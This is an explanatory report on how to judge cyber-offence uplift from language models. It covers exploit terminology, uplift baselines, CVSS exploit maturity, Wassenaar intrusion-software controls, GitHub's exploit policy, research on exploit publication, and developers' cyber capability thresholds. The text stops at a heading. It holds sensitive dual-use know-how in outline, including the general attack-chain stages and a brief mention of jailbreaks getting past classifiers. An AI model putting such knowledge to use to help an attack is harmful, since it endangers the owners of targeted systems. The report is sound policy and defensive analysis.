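# Cyber-offence uplift from language models: what counts as high-quality information for exploiting vulnerabilities and planning attacks

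## What uplift means and what could make attack information high-quality

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain software flaws, search code for them and write programs that exploit them. This helps defenders find and repair flaws sooner, but it can also help attackers. Anyone who builds, regulates or studies these models therefore has to judge when the help is good enough to matter to an attacker. "Uplift" is the usual word for how much better an attacker does with a model than with the tools and information available without it.

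Nobody has settled how much uplift is too much. Many developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or restrict release. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, notes that several of these thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and that the developer decides what those words mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises a policy that proposes to measure "material uplift" in trials but gives no figure for it.

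### Flaws and the tools that use them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an attacker break its security. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, lists sloppy code as one source, along with design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the surroundings.

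A vulnerability is a flaw, like a weak spot on a front-door lock that makes it spring open when pressed. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw, like a tool cut to press on that spot. According to CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*, an exploit may simply show that the flaw exists, or it may help an adversary attack a system. An exploit that only shows the flaw exists is a proof of concept. It is like a locksmith opening the lock in a vice on a workbench, which is little evidence that the tool would work on a stiff old door in the dark. CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, because a flaw may be exploitable only in a special configuration, and an installation without that configuration is safe.

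A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker either does not yet know about or has not yet patched, depending on the definition. The *zero day attack* entry in the US government's NIST glossary describes an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas NCSC New Zealand's *Rarangi kupu Glossary* counts any software vulnerability that currently has no patch. A vulnerability that the maker has announced but not patched is therefore a zero-day under the New Zealand definition but not the US one. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* warns that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things by the term.

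### From planning to execution

A single exploit is seldom a whole attack, because attackers have to complete a sequence of steps called the attack chain. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard version from the security firm Mandiant. The attacker studies the target from outside, breaks into a first machine and secures a foothold there. They then gain higher privileges, survey the network from the inside, move to other machines and take measures to keep their access, and they may repeat these four steps many times. Finally, they carry out their goal, such as stealing data or halting a service.

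Attack planning means choosing targets, gathering information about them and ordering the steps. It ends, and execution begins, roughly when the attacker first tries to break in. The boundary is less clear in practice. An intruder who surveys a network from the inside is planning the next move while carrying out the attack, and a programmer can write and test an exploit without touching anyone else's computer. The distinction still matters in policy. Microsoft, for example, rates partial help with planning as a lower risk than help with conducting destructive attacks.

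Uplift also depends on whether the help addresses a bottleneck, a step that defeats most people because it needs scarce skill, time or money. Even very good help changes little if everyone can already do the step. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers from the US standards agency, cites the grey-market prices of zero-days as a sign that many attackers cannot obtain them. It recommends that developers look for places where a model would relieve such a shortage.

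### Uplift depends on the baseline

Written out, the simplest measure of uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline

The baseline is whatever the attacker is assumed to have already, such as web search, public tools and perhaps an older model. Suppose 100 people of modest skill each get a week to complete one difficult step of an attack. With web search alone, 10 of them finish. With web search and an answer from a new model, 40 finish, so the uplift is 30 percentage points. Now suppose another model, free for anyone to download, gives an equally good answer, and 40 people finish with that one too. Measured against the free model, the new model's uplift is zero, even though its answer hasn't changed.

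Published documents differ on which comparison to make. Linder and colleagues mention internet search as the resource that makes simple help redundant. Amazon's threshold refers to "publicly available research or tools". NIST suggests comparing a model with existing models and with the software that attackers already run. The choice of baseline can decide the verdict and can also hide a trend. If ten successive models each add three percentage points to the success rate, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every release looks minor even though the rate rises from 10% to 40%. A fixed baseline shows this rise but is less useful for estimating what withholding the latest model would achieve.

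NIST distinguishes three effects a model can have on attacks: automation lets the same attackers attempt more attacks, attainment makes each attempt likelier to succeed, and accessibility brings in people who could not have attempted the attack before. Its worked example concerns automation. Suppose a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 0.8 of the time it used to, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If the harm per attack stays the same, total harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline. NIST calls the increase due to the model, here 0.25 times the baseline, the marginal risk.

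The 25% figure assumes perfect efficiency, and NIST expects that the real figure could be higher or lower. Extra targets may be harder to break into than the ones attackers chose first, which would lower it. Attacks that take less effort may also tempt more people to try, which would raise it. The example still shows that a model can add to harm without teaching anyone anything new. An expert who only saves a day a week also gets uplift, and a test that looks only for secret knowledge in the model's answers would miss it.

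### Six things "high-quality" can mean

High-quality attack information has no single agreed definition. Even the narrower term *technical vulnerability information* has two definitions in NIST's glossary. One is the flaw itself, and the other is a detailed description of the flaw, including the steps or code needed to exploit it. An official who complained that a model had released technical vulnerability information could mean either, but most of what an attacker would care about is covered only by the second.

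People who call attack information high-quality may mean that it is accurate, specific to a target, complete, effective when tried, usable by someone without expertise, or hard to get elsewhere. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to, as three familiar kinds of document show.

| Property | Textbook chapter on a class of flaw | Public advisory about one product | Tested exploit for that product |
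|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Usually | Yes, as far as the test went |
| Specific to a target | No | Names the product and versions, but no particular installation | Fits the versions and settings in the test |
| Complete | Explains the idea in full, an actual attack hardly at all | Often omits how to trigger the flaw | Covers one step of the attack chain |
| Works when tried | Contains nothing to try | Contains nothing to try, unless a proof of concept comes with it | Yes, under the conditions of the test |
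| Usable without expertise | For learning, yes; for attacking, no | For installing the fix, yes; for attacking, no | Sometimes, if its author packaged it well |
| Hard to get elsewhere | No | No | No if it is public; yes if the finder has kept it secret |

The textbook may be the most careful and thorough of the three, but it is the least useful to an attacker. The advisory's usefulness is harder to judge because publishers decide how much detail to include. CERT/CC notes that some vulnerability reports only warn of a general problem in a product, while others include working examples of how to attack it. Someone who understands nothing about the flaw may still be able to run the exploit, but it may fail on the next version of the program.

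How reliable an exploit has to be depends on the situation. NIST contrasts an attacker who can try repeatedly, for instance by debugging an exploit against a copy on their own machine, with one targeting a closely monitored remote system. An exploit that works one time in fifty may be enough for the first attacker, but the second may be detected after a single failure.

Unlike the other properties, availability elsewhere cannot be judged from the answer alone. A model might perfectly reproduce an exploit that has been on a public website for years. The answer would be accurate, specific, working and perhaps easy to use, but compared with web search it would give almost no uplift beyond the time saved in looking. The opposite case is harder to write a rule for. A single sentence that identifies the faulty component in a widely used program is incomplete, untested and useless to a novice, but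 it might be all an expert needs if nobody else knows about the fault.

### Judging an answer, a model or a person's results

Some disagreements about quality are about what to measure, which could be a single answer, a model's ability, or the model's effect on a person who uses it. NIST's draft describes methods for all three.

An expert uses a rubric to judge whether an answer's instructions are precise and accurate enough to be useful to a malicious actor. Developers need a huge number of these judgements because their products must accept or refuse each request. Many use a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those that fall under a rule. Users try to get round such safeguards with jailbreaks, prompting methods that make a model do what the safeguards should prevent.

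Most of this knowledge is dual-use, which makes the judgement harder because the same information helps attackers and defenders. Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to scan a private collection of code for common security flaws. The request could come from the company's own engineer or from an attacker with a stolen copy, and the right answer would be the same for both. They propose grading requests by technical content and ignoring the stated purpose, which a malicious user can invent. Refusing everything that might help an attacker would be simpler, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) considers a full restriction unlikely because defenders stand to gain so much from the same capabilities.

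Tests of a model's ability usually have it work as an agent, using tools and acting over many steps instead of only answering. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", which proves that it got in. Scoring is automatic, but the challenges are designed to be solvable and are smaller and tidier than real software. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model's training data may include published solutions. NIST therefore treats the challenges as better suited to comparing models than to directly predicting real-world performance. If a new model does worse on them than publicly available models, it is unlikely to be much better than those models at finding real vulnerabilities, but a high score is harder to interpret.

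A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. An agent in a range has to link many steps of the attack chain, which makes the test more like a real intrusion, though the Forum points out that ranges may contain no defenders to notice the intruder. In both kinds of test, the score also depends on how hard the testers worked to improve the model's performance. NIST reports that better prompts, tools and supporting software can raise performance significantly, so a low score may reflect a weak set-up.

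Measuring a model's effect on people requires human participants. In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to the model and another group only the baseline resources, then compare how the two groups do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of human uplift for the research organisation RAND. For tasks that cannot be cleanly separated into human and model parts, NIST regards testing the two together as the only directly meaningful measure.

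Results at one level do not necessarily hold at another. A novice may receive an excellent answer and still fail because they cannot tell it from a bad one or do not know what to ask next. Another novice may succeed with mediocre answers by asking twenty times. An agent that can run an attack from start to finish hardly needs a skilled user, so a study of how much people learn from the model would measure the wrong thing.

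## Grading exploit information before language models: severity scores and export controls

Security teams and governments were grading exploit information long before language models could produce any, and two of their schemes are still in use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) helps organisations decide which flaws to patch first, and one of its inputs describes how good the available exploits are. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of arms and dual-use goods, includes a control on the know-how for writing certain kinds of attack software. Neither scheme was made to judge a chatbot's answers, but their designers had to settle questions that now come up about AI, such as whether reliability matters more than scarcity and whether public information should count at all.

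### Exploit maturity in CVSS 3.1

FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its specifications. Under version 3.1, an analyst starts by giving a vulnerability a base score from 0 to 10. The base score reflects properties that stay the same over time, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw across a network and how much damage a successful attack would do. Optional "temporal" metrics then adjust the score for things that change, and one of these, exploit code maturity, grades the exploits that exist for the flaw. The formula is a multiplication, with the result rounded up to one decimal place:

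temporal score = base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence

Remediation level reflects whether a fix exists, and report confidence reflects how well established the flaw and its technical details are. Both equal 1 if the analyst leaves them undefined. With both at 1, a flaw with a base score of 9.8 scores as follows.

| Exploit code maturity | What exists for the flaw | Multiplier | Product | Final score |
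|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | No exploit code, or an exploit only in theory | 0.91 | 8.918 | 9.0 |
| Proof of concept | Code that fails in some situations and may need heavy reworking by a skilled attacker | 0.94 | 9.212 | 9.3 |
| Functional | Code that works in most situations where the flaw is present | 0.97 | 9.506 | 9.6 |
| High | Code that always works or spreads by itself, or a flaw that needs no code and whose details are widely known | 1.00 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

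The scores for no exploit and a self-spreading worm differ by only 0.8 points, and all four results fall in the "Critical" severity band (9.0 to 10.0). The unproven case stays there only because the formula rounds up. Ordinary rounding would give 8.9, which is "High". A team that patches by severity band would therefore treat all four situations alike. The multiplier can matter more near a boundary. For example, a base score of 7.5 drops to 6.9 if the exploit is unproven, which moves the flaw from "High" to "Medium". An official fix has a multiplier of 0.95, so a patch lowers the score about as much as having no exploit rather than a working one.

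FIRST includes exploit code in its severity score because easy-to-use public code adds unskilled people to the pool of attackers. NIST's draft guide for AI developers calls the same effect accessibility. The four levels combine accessibility with other properties on the list of what "high-quality" can mean. At higher levels, the code is more reliable, demands less skill and is easier to obtain. These properties usually improve together as people refine an exploit, but the scale gives an analyst no way to record an exploit that works perfectly but that only an expert can operate.

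The grade applies to the vulnerability, not to any one document about it. Suppose a researcher posts a rough proof of concept on Monday, and on Friday somebody else releases a dependable tool for the same flaw. The grade rises from proof of concept to high, although the researcher's file hasn't changed. If a third person then publishes a much clearer tool, the grade stays the same. Comparing the grade before and after a publication would crudely measure what the publication added, but only if it raised the grade. This measure would also count every such rise equally, whether the improvement took an afternoon or six months of expert work.

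CVSS does not measure how hard a vulnerability is to find, because analysts must score every metric as if the attacker had already located it. That is reasonable for deciding which known flaws to patch first. It is a serious omission for judging a language model, because a model that points to an unknown flaw may save an attacker more work than one that tidies up an existing exploit.

Many users never see the maturity grade. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of flaws, supplies base scores but not the temporal scores that account for exploit maturity. Leaving exploit maturity undefined gives the same result as selecting "high", so a published base score amounts to a worst case.

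### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. As FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* sets out, it dropped remediation level and report confidence, and renamed exploit code maturity "exploit maturity". The new specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, has three values in place of the old four:

- **Attacked** applies if anyone has reported an attempted or successful attack on the flaw, or if tools that simplify exploiting it are available, publicly or privately.
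- **Proof-of-Concept** applies if exploit code is public but there are no known attacks and no known tools of that kind.
- **Unreported** applies if there is no knowledge of public exploit code, attacks or simplifying tools.

The metric no longer distinguishes code that works in most situations from code that works in all of them. It now depends largely on evidence of use rather than technical merit. A flaw gets the top rating if one criminal group has tried a clumsy exploit for it, but may get only a middle rating if the exploit is elegant and nobody is known to have used it. This suits defenders, who care more about what attackers are doing than about how well exploits are written, but it makes the metric less useful for judging exploit code itself.

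Version 4.0 also abandoned the multiplication. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups of comparable severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them from the answers. Exploit maturity is one of the properties that determine a flaw's group, and it can now change the score much more. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw on a well-protected system. Other adjustments lower its score to 5.4, and marking its exploit maturity as unreported then lowers it to 2.0. Under the 3.1 formula, the equivalent step would have lowered the score only from 5.4 to 5.0.

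The default is still the worst case, so a flaw with no information about exploits gets the same score as one under attack. According to the guide, this is unrepresentative because only 3% to 5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. FIRST expects each organisation to look up the evidence and set the value itself, and the guide acknowledges that different intelligence sources may lead to different values for the same flaw.

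Version 4.0 has an optional metric, "Automatable", that comes closer to covering a whole attack. It records whether attackers can reliably automate reconnaissance, attack preparation, delivery and exploitation across many targets. It does not affect the numerical score, but FIRST includes it as additional information for organisations that want to handle potential worms separately.

### Wassenaar and the know-how for intrusion software

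CVSS grades what is already available. Export controls are meant to stop information from reaching some people, so the officials who write them have to describe in advance which information is dangerous. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of sensitive items, and each writes them into its own law. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items* (2025) does this for the EU.

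In 2013 the participating states added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list, after researchers and journalists had documented sales of commercial spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and reporters. To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or overcome a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this description because they take over a program's execution.

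The control covers systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and separately the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that the American version works the same way. A finished exploit may therefore escape the control even though an explanation of how to write it does not. The drafters wanted to reach the companies that build and supply spyware platforms without criminalising travellers whose laptops are infected.

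In export law, "technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of technical data, such as plans, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) defines "development" as every stage before production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. Teaching someone to write intrusion software could therefore fall under the control even if the teacher provided no documents.

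A general note to the list narrows this considerably by directing controls at "required" technology, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for giving a product its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. An account of how to defeat a particular phone's protections might well qualify, but an introduction to programming does not, because although it may be necessary for writing intrusion software, it isn't peculiarly responsible for anything the software does. Required technology is similar to a bottleneck in that both are the part of the work that ordinary knowledge does not supply.

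The same note excludes basic scientific research and technology in the public domain, meaning information available without restrictions on passing it on. Information in a book that is sold or copyrighted still counts as public domain. Both exclusions apply across the dual-use list and long predate the dispute over exploits.

A researcher in Britain might write ten pages on how to get past a popular phone's protections and run code on it. If they email the pages to a private client abroad, the control may apply. It does not apply if they publish the pages on an open website, although many more potential attackers can then read them. Since 2017, sending them to the phone's maker to get the flaw fixed has also been exempt. The pages are equally accurate, complete and effective in all three cases, but their legal status depends on who receives them and whether they are publicly available.

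### Why researchers objected

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, noted in 2015 that the intrusion software control was defined more broadly than the control on internet surveillance systems added at the same time. Other entries for computers were often more precise. For most goods on the list, officials can measure a relevant property, such as a laser's output power, but no comparable number separates a dangerous account of an exploit from a harmless one. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) centre their history of the dispute, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, on the ambiguity of such definitions.

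In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2015) to write the 2013 controls into American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that eventually followed, records almost 300 comments on the proposal and sorts the complaints into three groups. Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, many said that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and many warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

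The last complaint was that the rules would hinder routine security work across borders. A researcher who finds a flaw often needs to show the maker, who may be in another country, how an attacker would exploit it. Without those details the maker may not be persuaded to fix the flaw, but they are also the part of the report most likely to count as controlled technology. Incident response raises the same problem with less time to resolve it, because teams in several countries may need to exchange samples and analysis within hours. Google said in its objection that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan that autumn, citing the difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar rules there.

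These complaints show that the wording covered a lot of defensive work. They are weaker evidence of how much damage the controls did where they were already law, because the American version never took effect in its 2015 form and companies had a reason to describe the worst case. Still, the criticism persuaded the US government to drop the proposal and renegotiate the Wassenaar text in 2016 and 2017.

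### The 2017 exemptions

The participating states published the new wording in December 2017. The entries for hardware and software now referred to "command and control", which aimed them more directly at tools for running malicious operations. A note excluded products that only deliver basic software updates, since these also send code to other people's machines. The important change for exploit information was a note to the technology entry that exempted exchanges for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

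Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The UK list defines cyber incident response as exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on the recipient's role, so sending a file to the product's maker or a national response team qualifies, but sending the same file to a broker who buys zero-days to resell to an intelligence agency does not.

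Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the changes while describing how unpopular the arrangement had been among security professionals. The exemptions removed the most damaging cases, but nobody found a way to describe the technical content of a dangerous exploit without also covering defenders' reports. The negotiators instead kept the broad description and exempted defenders by purpose and recipient.

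That approach is harder to apply to a chatbot. An exporter usually knows the customer or can find out who they are, but a language model's developer may know little more than an email address and a stated reason. This is why Linder and colleagues disregard stated purposes. Export law does consider purpose, because its drafters could not separate the cases they cared about by content alone.

### The American rule and later changes to the text

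The United States adopted the revised controls through an interim rule in October 2021. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, set 19 January 2022 as the starting date and later postponed it to 7 March. The rule added control entries for intrusion software platforms and for the technology to develop intrusion software. It also created a new permission called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE.

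ACE allows exports of the controlled items to most destinations without an individual licence. It does not cover a short list of countries under the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. It also excludes government customers in a longer list of countries, with some exceptions for investigating and responding to incidents. It excludes private customers in countries of particular concern, such as China and Russia, unless they fall into a favoured category or the export serves disclosure or incident response. Whatever the destination, exporters may not use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

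The technology entry keeps the 2017 exemptions for disclosure and incident response, and they apply to any kind of recipient. The bureau reserved the right to ask exporters for information about exempt exchanges to check compliance. Published software and technology remain outside the regulations.

The bureau expected the rule to have a minimal impact, but it had little data on exports of exploit information. Customs records showed 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing entries that the rule amended, 120 of them to countries where ACE would not be available for ordinary private customers. There were no records for the new technology entry, so the bureau estimated licence numbers from general figures on trade in telecommunications and computer services. Nobody had counted these exports before the control, because an email explaining an exploit does not pass through a port. It is therefore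 hard to tell how many exports the control has stopped.

The core text on intrusion software appears to have changed little since 2017. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which covers the Wassenaar list of December 2024, records no amendment to the intrusion software entries. It does record a small change to the definition of "technology", which now includes algorithms among its examples of technical data. An attack procedure written as an algorithm was arguably covered already, but the new wording makes that easier to argue.

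The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, but none on intrusion software. The next regular plenary was due in December 2026. Any revision needs consensus among the participating states, which include the United States and Russia. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia has blocked several proposed additions to the lists, and that a growing number of states have responded by adopting their own controls. Governments that want different rules for exploit information may therefore have to write them nationally. The US Commerce Department applied national controls to AI in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model.

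### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Private companies also have to decide what exploit information to host, often within hours. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already exploiting. Eight days later a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, the code-sharing site Microsoft has owned since 2018. GitHub removed it within hours. GitHub told the news site Motherboard that such code has educational and research value, but that this code concerned a recently disclosed vulnerability under active attack.

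Researchers who examined the code said it needed some corrections to work, so it was strictly a proof of concept under CVSS 3.1. Version 4.0 did not exist yet, but under it the code's release would not have changed the flaws' grade, because reported attacks would already have put them at the top of the scale. The security company ESET reported on the day of the removal that at least ten advanced hacking groups were exploiting the flaws, and those groups did not need Jang's file to do so.

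GitHub's decision makes more sense if the worry was about everybody else. On 9 March, the day before the post, Microsoft put the number of vulnerable servers at a little over 100,000. While so many remained vulnerable, an attacker who could fix small bugs but could not have written the exploit from scratch could gain a lot from the code. Critics replied that defenders needed the code to test their own systems, and that GitHub hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. The second complaint was about fairness rather than uplift, but it carried weight because the removal protected the products of Microsoft, GitHub's owner.

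In June 2021, after consulting researchers, GitHub adopted a policy that explicitly permits dual-use security content, including exploits. The policy prohibits using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or disabled services. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a file if attackers are using the site to deliver an exploit or malicious software. It usually does so by requiring readers to log in, and removes the file only as a last resort. The owner can appeal. The policy thus shifted the focus from how well the code works to whether it is part of an attack in progress.

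### Do attacks follow public exploits?

The case for restricting exploit code rests partly on the claim that publication leads to attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of Symantec's research laboratory searched data from 11 million Windows computers for traces of zero-day attacks. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before public disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This is strong evidence that publicity can turn a rare, targeted attack into a common one. But the sample is small and includes only flaws that some attackers already knew about, and the study measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, not of releasing an exploit for it.

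Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined exploit code more directly in *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018). About 23% of published vulnerabilities had exploit code, and about 2% showed signs of use in real attacks. A flaw was seven times as likely to be attacked if exploit code existed. These figures imply that roughly 6% of flaws with exploit code came under observed attack, compared with a little under 1% of the others. Public code was therefore a useful warning sign, although most flaws that had it were not seen to be attacked.

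The sevenfold difference does not show that the code caused the attacks. Researchers write exploits for widely used products with serious flaws, and attackers prefer the same targets. Sometimes people publish an exploit because attacks have already begun. Security companies also write detection rules from public exploits, so their sensors detect attacks that resemble those exploits more reliably than other attacks. All three effects would make publication look more dangerous than it is.

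In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that attackers had exploited 4,183 of about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018, or 5.5%. Only about half of those 4,183 had public exploit code. Many attackers wrote their own exploits or obtained them privately, so a large share of the attacks could still have happened if exploits had been kept off public websites. The study doesn't show how many of the remaining attacks depended on public code, which anyone setting a policy on publication would need to know.

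Supporters of disclosure can point to a 2010 study in which Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues estimated that disclosing a vulnerability made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Exploit code also lets defenders check whether a patch works, find vulnerable machines and write rules to detect attacks. The code doesn't have to be public for these uses, but a small company's administrator or an independent researcher may have no other way to get it.

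Withholding an exploit also achieves less once a patch is out, because attackers can see from the patch what the maker changed. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a system that compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs and generated exploits automatically, often within minutes. Some of those exploits only crashed the program, so the result does not show that every patch yields a dependable attack. Still, the baseline for judging a public exploit has to include what a capable attacker could work out from the patch.

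Delaying publication is a partial compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a fix. Since 2021, if the fix arrives on time, it has waited another 30 days before publishing technical details. The details are just as good after those 30 days, but they work against fewer systems because more people have installed the patch.

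## Capability thresholds in Microsoft's and other developers' risk frameworks

CVSS and the export rules grade existing information, but an AI developer has to judge a model that can produce new information on request, usually before the public has used it. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other developers promised, with government backing, to manage the most severe risks from their advanced models and publish how they would do so. Many of the resulting frameworks include a capability threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold applies to the model as a whole, so a single dangerous answer is not enough to show that a model has crossed it.

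### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from February 2025 and was last revised in February 2026, has four risk levels for offensive cyber operations.

| Level | What the model does for an attacker | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps gather public information about cyber threats, but "cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack" | Microsoft may release it under its ordinary rules for AI products |
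| Medium | Makes a low-skilled person better at simple phishing, spoofing or social engineering by partly automating tasks such as "generic target identification and planning (but not execution)" | As for Low |
| High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a person of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or developing complex malware | Further review and safeguards before release, and security that would stop most cybercrime groups from stealing the model |
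| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts carry out new strategies against hardened targets | As for High, but with the strongest security Microsoft has |

Microsoft tests models in two stages. It first screens each model with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Only models that do well get a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out their full cyber ability with better prompts, extra tools or additional training. The screen saves effort, but it could miss a model that is mediocre at mathematics and unusually good at finding software flaws. Microsoft intends to replace the screen with more direct tests as those improve.

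The deeper assessment first assigns the model a level without safeguards. If the level is High or Critical, Microsoft adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and tests it again. The model must then be rated Low or Medium before release. If Microsoft cannot lower the rating enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. The four levels therefore measure both what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards and what an attacker could still get out of it with them. The second rating is less reliable the more easily jailbreaks can bypass the safeguards.

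### A plan without an exploit

A model might correctly identify which of a named hospital's systems an attacker should target, and in what order, but write no exploit. This model is above Low because it can meaningfully plan an attack. Medium seems to fit because it covers planning without execution, but its definition includes the word "generic". If "generic" describes only the identification of targets, any amount of planning stays at Medium. If it also describes the planning, a plan for one particular hospital exceeds Medium without obviously reaching High.

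Microsoft's High threshold depends on whether the model improves someone's ability to "create and conduct" a destructive attack. Zero-day exploits and malware are only examples, so an attack plan could also qualify. A plan would greatly help someone who had a working exploit and did not know where to use it, but it would be little help to someone with no exploit and no means of getting one. The most sensible reading is that a plan counts towards High only if planning was the attacker's bottleneck, though assessors have to infer this from Microsoft's wording.

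High and Critical also overlap. A low-skilled person who uses a model to find a new chain of flaws and shut down a power company fits both descriptions. In one respect Critical is easier to reach, because High requires a highly disruptive or destructive attack, whereas Critical requires only that a low-skilled person can find and exploit "major vulnerabilities". A novice who broke into an unimportant website through a serious flaw would meet the description of Critical but not High. Microsoft avoids this overlap in its levels for chemical and biological weapons, where help for medium-skilled people counts as High and help for low-skilled people as Critical. The cyber levels overlap because High covers "low-to-medium" skill.

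The overlap between the High and Critical levels does little harm to the release decision, since both require further review and safeguards, but it matters more for how strongly Microsoft protects the model against theft. A gap in the wording may be more serious. The High level covers people of low to medium skill, and for experts, the Critical level requires novel strategies against hardened targets. An expert gang that used a model to attack ten times as many poorly defended hospitals, with methods the gang already knew, would fit neither description, even though this is the kind of harm that NIST's draft guide calls automation.

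### What other developers have changed since January 2026

The Frontier Model Forum compiled six companies' cyber thresholds in a table that was accurate as of January 2026, but parts of it went out of date within months. The table lists an Anthropic threshold for models that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum's report came out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists four thresholds, none of which is about cyber offence: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic now describes tiers for assessing cyber offence in its compliance framework for California's AI law, one of the separate documents it keeps for legal obligations.

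Meta has also replaced its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the earlier version, in which the top threshold applied to a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave significant uplift but was not the only way to carry out the scenario fell one level lower, and Meta would not release it. Under the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta instead assesses whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

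A model can meet the new criterion much more easily. If two companies' models could each help an attacker bring down a corporate network, neither would uniquely enable the attack, but both might contribute substantially. However, the promised response is now less direct. In the earlier version, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and safeguards could not reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence in the new version no longer mentions stopping and refers to a table of measures.

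Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, did not change the wording of its cyber threshold. The update introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for cyber, so a model that made moderately damaging cyberattacks easier would not reach a threshold by doing so.

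OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. This framework has three tiers, and the upper two largely repeat High and Critical. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

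### Four choices behind every threshold

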